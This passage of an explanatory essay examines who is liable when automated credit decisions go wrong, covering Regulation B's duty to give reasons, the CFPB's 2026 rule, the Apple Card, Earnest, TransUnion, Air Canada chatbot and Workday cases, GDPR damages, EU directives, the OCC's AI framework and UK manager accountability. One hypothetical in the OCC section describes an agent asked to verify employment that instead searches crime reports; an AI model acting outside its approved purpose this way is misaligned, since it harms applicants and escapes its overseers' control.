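| Lender, United States | Discrimination, or a refusal without specific reasons | The discrimination, or the defect in the notice | Her loss, up to 10,000 dollars in punitive damages, and legal costs |
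| Bureau, United States | Careless record-keeping | That it did not follow reasonable procedures | Her loss and legal costs, and more if the breach was wilful |
| Lender or bureau, EU | A breach of the GDPR | The breach, the damage and the link between them | Her loss, and usually a modest sum for distress |
| Vendor, United States | Taking part in an unlawful credit decision | That it regularly takes part in such decisions | The same as from the lender, if a court agrees |
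| Vendor, EU | A defective product | A defect and a kind of damage the law covers | Nothing for a purely financial loss |
| Senior manager, United Kingdom | Failing to take reasonable steps | The firm's breach and the manager's failure, which the regulator must prove | Nothing |

None of these laws is aimed at a loan officer who passes on an automated decision, though the officer's employer could still discipline him.

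### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, age or marital status. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the details in Regulation B.

Both apply to "creditors". Under Regulation B, a creditor is anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business, including by setting the terms. One loan can therefore have several creditors. But a company is liable for another creditor's violation only if it knew or had reasonable notice of the conduct before it became involved.

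A creditor must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B expressly treats failure to reach a qualifying score as an insufficient reason, so a letter that said only "your score was below 580" would break the rule even if it were true.

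The reasons a lender gives must be the ones that actually counted against the applicant, even if she would not see how they relate to repaying a loan. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies, made the same point in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026): "You can't just say 'The AI said so.'" In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on its sample form when the real reason was something else.

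In an American notice, the lender may still write only "delinquent credit obligations", without saying which debt it means or how many points that debt took off the woman's score. The EU's judges have suggested that a company could tell a person how the result would have changed with different data, but Regulation B doesn't require this. The lender's phrase would at least alert her to an unpaid debt in her file.

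Regulation B also excuses some mistakes. If a carefully tested software update drops the reasons from the applicant's letter, the lender has not broken the notice rule as long as it had reasonable procedures to prevent such errors and corrects the letter once it discovers the problem. A lender that knowingly bought a model it could not explain would struggle to argue that the resulting failure to give reasons was a clerical error.

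An applicant who sues successfully can recover her actual loss, punitive damages of up to $10,000, and her legal costs. In a class action, the law caps total punitive damages at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. If a large lender sent the same defective letter to 50,000 people, each would receive at most $10 in punitive damages.

### What the CFPB changed

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents. A circular only explains how an agency reads the law, so withdrawing one does not remove a lender's duty to give specific reasons, which comes from the ECOA and Regulation B.

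The CFPB's rule of 22 April 2026 went further by amending Regulation B itself. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the rule removes every reference to disparate impact, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. These changes took effect on 21 July and do not relax the duty to give reasons.

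Disparate impact is discrimination by effect. A claim usually has three stages:

1. The applicant shows that a neutral practice excludes one group disproportionately.
2. The lender shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The applicant shows that another practice would meet the need with less harm to the group.

Alcarva's comparison of models shows how this could work. The neural network approved the disadvantaged group at 58% of the rate for other applicants, which would be strong evidence at the first stage. The lender would reply that the network was the most accurate model. The applicant could then point to the debiased model, which raised the ratio to 84% and was only slightly less accurate. A court would have to decide whether the small gain in accuracy justified using the neural network instead.

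In its new rule, the CFPB concluded that the ECOA's phrase "on the basis of" does not refer to the effects of an action, according to KPMG (2026). A lender still breaks the law if it deliberately uses race, or picks a stand-in for race in order to exclude people. On the CFPB's reading, it probably does not break the law if its model finds the stand-in by itself, which is the more likely way for software to discriminate.

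The old position was less settled than critics of the change tend to suggest. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the ECOA covers disparate impact, and the CFPB had given lenders little practical guidance. FedScoop's *CFPB urged by consumer groups to take action on banks’ use* describes a 2024 letter in which Consumer Reports and the Consumer Federation of America complained that the agency had never clearly said when lenders must look for a less discriminatory model.

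The CFPB's new position is not secure. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that judges must interpret statutes without deferring to agencies, and Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's view. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reported in August that the National Fair Housing Alliance is suing to overturn the rule. It also reported that the Federal Trade Commission has abandoned disparate impact too, while Illinois has enacted its own disparate-impact standard for credit decisions. Mortgage applicants can also bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015.

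An applicant in Chicago may therefore have a claim that an applicant with the same score in another state has lost.

### Apple Card and Earnest

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. By his account, customer service staff could only attribute the difference to the algorithm. New York's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

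The department examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, either intentional or in effect. Spouses who shared their money often had different credit histories, for example because one held the cards and the mortgage while the other was only an authorised user. The bank assessed each person separately, as the law allows. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

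A large gap between two spouses is thus poor evidence of discrimination, and it took a regulator with access to the whole data set to establish that. The inquiry could not decide whether it is fair to judge married people on their individual credit histories, which is a question about the rules of credit scoring. Women who have run a household on a husband's card might reasonably complain about those rules.

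Massachusetts reached a different result with Earnest, a student-loan company. In July 2025 the state's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement. Her office alleged that one of Earnest's models had counted the default rate of an applicant's college against the applicant, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic borrowers. It also alleged that Earnest had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, had not tested its models for unfair effects, and had sent some applicants inaccurate reasons for a refusal.

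The college default rate predicts repayment but still seems unfair, because an applicant cannot change how other graduates of her college behaved. Earnest agreed to test its models and keep records of them. No court ruled on the allegations, so the settlement is weak evidence of what the law requires, though it is better evidence that a state can act while federal agencies are withdrawing.

Only the lender's data could settle either matter. Both regulators could demand that data, but the woman with a score of 571 knows only her own result.

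### The credit bureau

American law takes nearly the opposite view of the bureau's role in a refusal from the SCHUFA ruling. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit report must name the bureau and tell her that it did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The bureau's duties concern the accuracy of the file. The applicant can see her file for free and dispute its contents, and the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate.

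A credit bureau is liable for a wrong entry only if the consumer shows that it failed to follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. If a clerk merged two files without comparing dates of birth, that is good evidence of such a failure. A careless bureau must compensate the consumer for actual loss and legal costs. If the bureau broke the law wilfully, the consumer can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, as well as punitive damages.

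The Supreme Court dealt with a similar mistake in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A car dealer would not sell Sergio Ramirez a car on his own credit because TransUnion's report marked him as a possible match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The class action covered 8,185 people with the same kind of alert, but TransUnion had sent only 1,853 of their reports to a business during the relevant period. The court held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm from the false alert, so they could not claim damages for it in federal court.

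The woman would meet that requirement because the lender used her file. Someone with an equally false file who had not yet applied for anything would probably have to wait until the harm happened.

A British case, *Smeaton v Equifax* (2013), shows how hard it can be to prove that an error caused a loss. Equifax had kept a bankruptcy order on a man's file years after a court cancelled it, and he blamed the entry for a bank's refusal to lend to his business. The Court of Appeal held that Equifax had not broken its data protection duties and that he had not shown that the entry caused his losses. Causation is easier for an applicant to prove when the lender uses a one-line rule, since anyone can compare 594 with 580, than when an officer weighs twenty facts in his head and can always say that he would have refused the applicant anyway.

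### Damages under the GDPR

In the EU, the woman could claim against the bureau and the lender under Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers financial loss and distress. The Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a claimant must prove a breach, damage and a causal link, but that distress need not reach any minimum level of seriousness.

Under the GDPR, the company is then presumed to have been at fault unless it proves otherwise. Blaming the clerk would not help the bureau. In *juris* (2024), a company kept sending advertising to a lawyer after he had objected. It argued that someone on its staff had ignored instructions. The court ruled that a company cannot escape liability simply by pointing to a mistake by someone working under its authority.

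These rules favour her, but the sums are small. Another woman, in Germany, sought at least 6,000 euros for harm to her reputation after her mobile phone company reported a disputed debt to SCHUFA. An appeal court awarded her 500 euros, and in January 2025 the Federal Court of Justice refused to increase the award because such damages are meant to compensate, not to deter. If the woman in the loan case received the same amount on top of her 510 euros, she would have about 1,000 euros.

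To deter companies from breaking the rules on automated decisions, a data protection authority can fine them up to 20 million euros or 4% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the applicant receives none of that money.

She might also have a claim for discrimination if the model used a forbidden characteristic. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal considered the case of a man whom the lender Svea Ekonomi had refused credit for an online purchase. The company had scored him on statistics about his age, sex, native language and place of residence, without looking at his own income or payment history. He would have passed if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a fine of 100,000 euros, payable only if the company continued it. The discrimination was easy to prove because the lender had used these characteristics openly. It would have been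 much harder to detect if a neural network had inferred them from other facts.

### Can the lender blame its software or its vendor?

A Canadian airline tried the first excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. The airline's policy, stated correctly on another page of its website, did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that it could not be liable for what the chatbot had told him. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page against another.

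Moffatt won about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, and he had relied on a false statement, not on a refusal. The woman would have a similar case if a lender's chatbot told her she was approved. The general point is old. Software cannot own money or appear in court, so a law that made it liable would leave the victim with nobody to sue.

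Blaming the vendor is more promising, at least for an applicant who wants a second defendant. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, Derek Mobley claims that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. He had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software, and one rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied.

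Workday replied that it was not an employer. In July 2024 the judge allowed the case to go ahead because Workday could be an agent of the employers, which, according to Mobley, had handed the traditional job of rejecting candidates to its software. She distinguished this from using a tool such as a spreadsheet, which takes no part in the choice. In May 2025 she let Mobley seek other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

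The argument applies less clearly to lending, because American employment statutes expressly include an employer's agents, while the ECOA defines a creditor in different terms. Under Regulation B, the test is whether a company regularly takes part in credit decisions. A vendor that sells a formula and never hears of the applicant has a good argument that it does not. A vendor that also recommends the cut-off is at greater risk of being treated as a creditor, and one whose system refuses applicants on the lender's behalf resembles Workday. Courts have not yet settled which vendors count as creditors.

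If the applicant sues only the lender, the lender may still recover the money from the vendor under their contract. The vendor in the loan case had disclaimed all responsibility for the scores, so that lender could not. Insurance may not cover the loss either, because standard policies leave significant gaps for AI, according to the American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026).

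### Two European directives

The new Product Liability Directive might seem to make the vendor liable. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable even without fault. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and, in difficult technical cases, can presume the defect or the causal link.

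The directive does not cover the woman's 510 euros. It covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. Under its preamble, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. The clerk did corrupt some data, but the bureau held them for its business, and the cause was the clerk's carelessness rather than a defective product. The directive might apply if a defective model wrongly refused someone a loan and she became clinically depressed as a result. She would still have to show that the defect caused her illness, which would be difficult after a single refusal.

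A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have suited her better. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for fault-based claims, and unlike the product rules, it did not limit the kinds of damage covered. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, which include credit scoring. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, the court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the system's output.

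The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The withdrawal left existing claims intact, so an applicant can still sue under national law for a careless refusal where that law compensates purely financial loss. But the applicant must find the evidence without those two aids, and now has to rely on the GDPR's right to an explanation for much of it.

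### What American bank supervisors can do

Supervisors can examine a lender's systems before anyone sues, but they do not decide whether the woman gets her money. In joint guidance from 2023, the three federal banking agencies told banks that hiring an outside company does not reduce their responsibility to obey the law. In June 2026 Sexton, citing Reuters, reported that examiners were asking banks how they used AI in lending, what human oversight they had, and whether vendors and their subcontractors met the banks' standards.

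The agencies' guidance on models gives examiners little to enforce. The April 2026 version, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same text. The guidance covers the kind of statistical model that produced the 571, but not generative or agentic AI, and it is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC (2026) states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism".

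On 4 November, the OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework for the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Its title is the Trump administration's term for AI. The framework helps examiners assess how banks use AI, including in credit decisions. It does not set expectations for banks, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) emphasises.

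The framework sorts uses of AI into four tiers by what could go wrong, however simple the technology. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) lists real-time credit decisions among the examples in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the one below. The law firm also notes that human review should amount to more than "a nominal click", and that examiners may treat a system acting outside its approved purpose as a failure of control even if the result looks reasonable. If an agent was told to verify an applicant's job and searched for her name in crime reports, the search would already be outside its approved purpose, even if the agent had not gone on to mark the wrong woman as a fraud risk.

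Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the framework later that month. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group said the framework ignores the risk that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, and omits the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks. Better Markets also said the OCC was inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

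The first two objections, as NJTODAY.NEWS reports them, seem too strong. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the framework scores a system partly on whether its output can be traced to reasons good enough for an adverse-action notice, and that under the framework AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one of the framework's six parts as covering who is accountable for a system and whether the board receives proper reports. Checking that the board receives reports is admittedly weaker than telling directors that they will answer for the result.

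Better Markets makes a stronger case when it argues for binding requirements. It has called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already requires the explanation in principle, but the audits would be new.

Examiners also have less power to make banks fix problems. According to Crowell & Moring, standards that took effect on 2 November 2026 let the OCC issue a "matter requiring attention", its formal demand that a bank fix a problem, only for an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk. A possible future violation is not enough. A vague refusal letter that has already gone out would still qualify if it broke Regulation B, but a model that might produce such letters probably would not, because refusing good borrowers for small loans rarely endangers a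 bank. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the regulators to scrap such limits, though her request was about cyber risks from AI, not lending.

None of this applies to online lenders that are not banks. The states regulate those lenders, and so does the CFPB to the extent that it chooses to enforce the law.

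### Naming a manager in advance

When many people contribute to a decision, the United Kingdom makes one person responsible in advance. Its senior managers regime began with banks in 2016 and expanded to most other financial firms, including consumer lenders, in 2019. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval, and the firm must file a statement of what that person is responsible for. In the loan case, the statement would show who was responsible for credit risk when the risk team chose 580.

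The regulator can penalise a manager for her firm's breach of a rule only if it proves that the breach occurred, that she was responsible for that part of the business, and that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have been expected to take. A manager who signed whatever the vendor sent her has no defence, but one who had the model tested, read the results and followed up complaints does, even if she could not have calculated the score herself.

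The best precedent involves banking software, not credit scoring. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many people could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank 48.65 million pounds. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, 81,620 pounds. He had relied on a supplier's assurance of its own readiness without taking reasonable steps to check it. A lender's manager who accepted a vendor's word about a scoring model could be in a similar position.

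The regime gives the woman no claim against the manager. She could complain to the lender and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the lender to compensate her. If the threat to the manager works, it does so by making the manager ask more questions before the cut-off takes effect. It also depends on a regulator that investigates, because a statement of responsibilities won't deter managers who expect that no one will look it up.

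### Liability that has gone and liability that is hard to use

Lawmakers have removed very little liability, in the narrow sense, for automated credit decisions. The CFPB's rule is the clearest case of removal, and a court may still overturn it. The Product Liability Directive removed none, because European product law already excluded purely financial loss. When the Commission dropped the proposed AI Liability Directive, it gave up rules that would have made claims easier to prove. The OCC's new standards limit what examiners may demand, but they do not make any previously unlawful refusal of credit lawful.

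The main problem is that existing claims are expensive to pursue. If a European lawyer charges 200 euros an hour and needs ten hours, the woman would spend 2,000 euros to claim about 1,000. The loser often pays the winner's costs, but that helps her only if she is confident of winning, which is difficult when the bureau holds the evidence she needs. An American lawyer might take such a case because the ECOA makes a losing lender pay the applicant's legal fees.

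EU law allows qualified organisations to sue on behalf of many consumers at once, including under the GDPR and the consumer credit rules, which spreads the cost of a claim. These group claims suit an error that affects everyone in the same way, such as a letter that leaves out the right to a human assessment. They are less suited to an error in one file, such as a mix-up between two women with the same name, because an organisation is unlikely to find it.

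Whether moral philosophers are right about responsibility gaps makes no practical difference for an error like that. The bureau is liable, its clerk's carelessness is easy to describe, and the law presumes the bureau's fault, but the woman still has to discover that the telephone bill is in its records.
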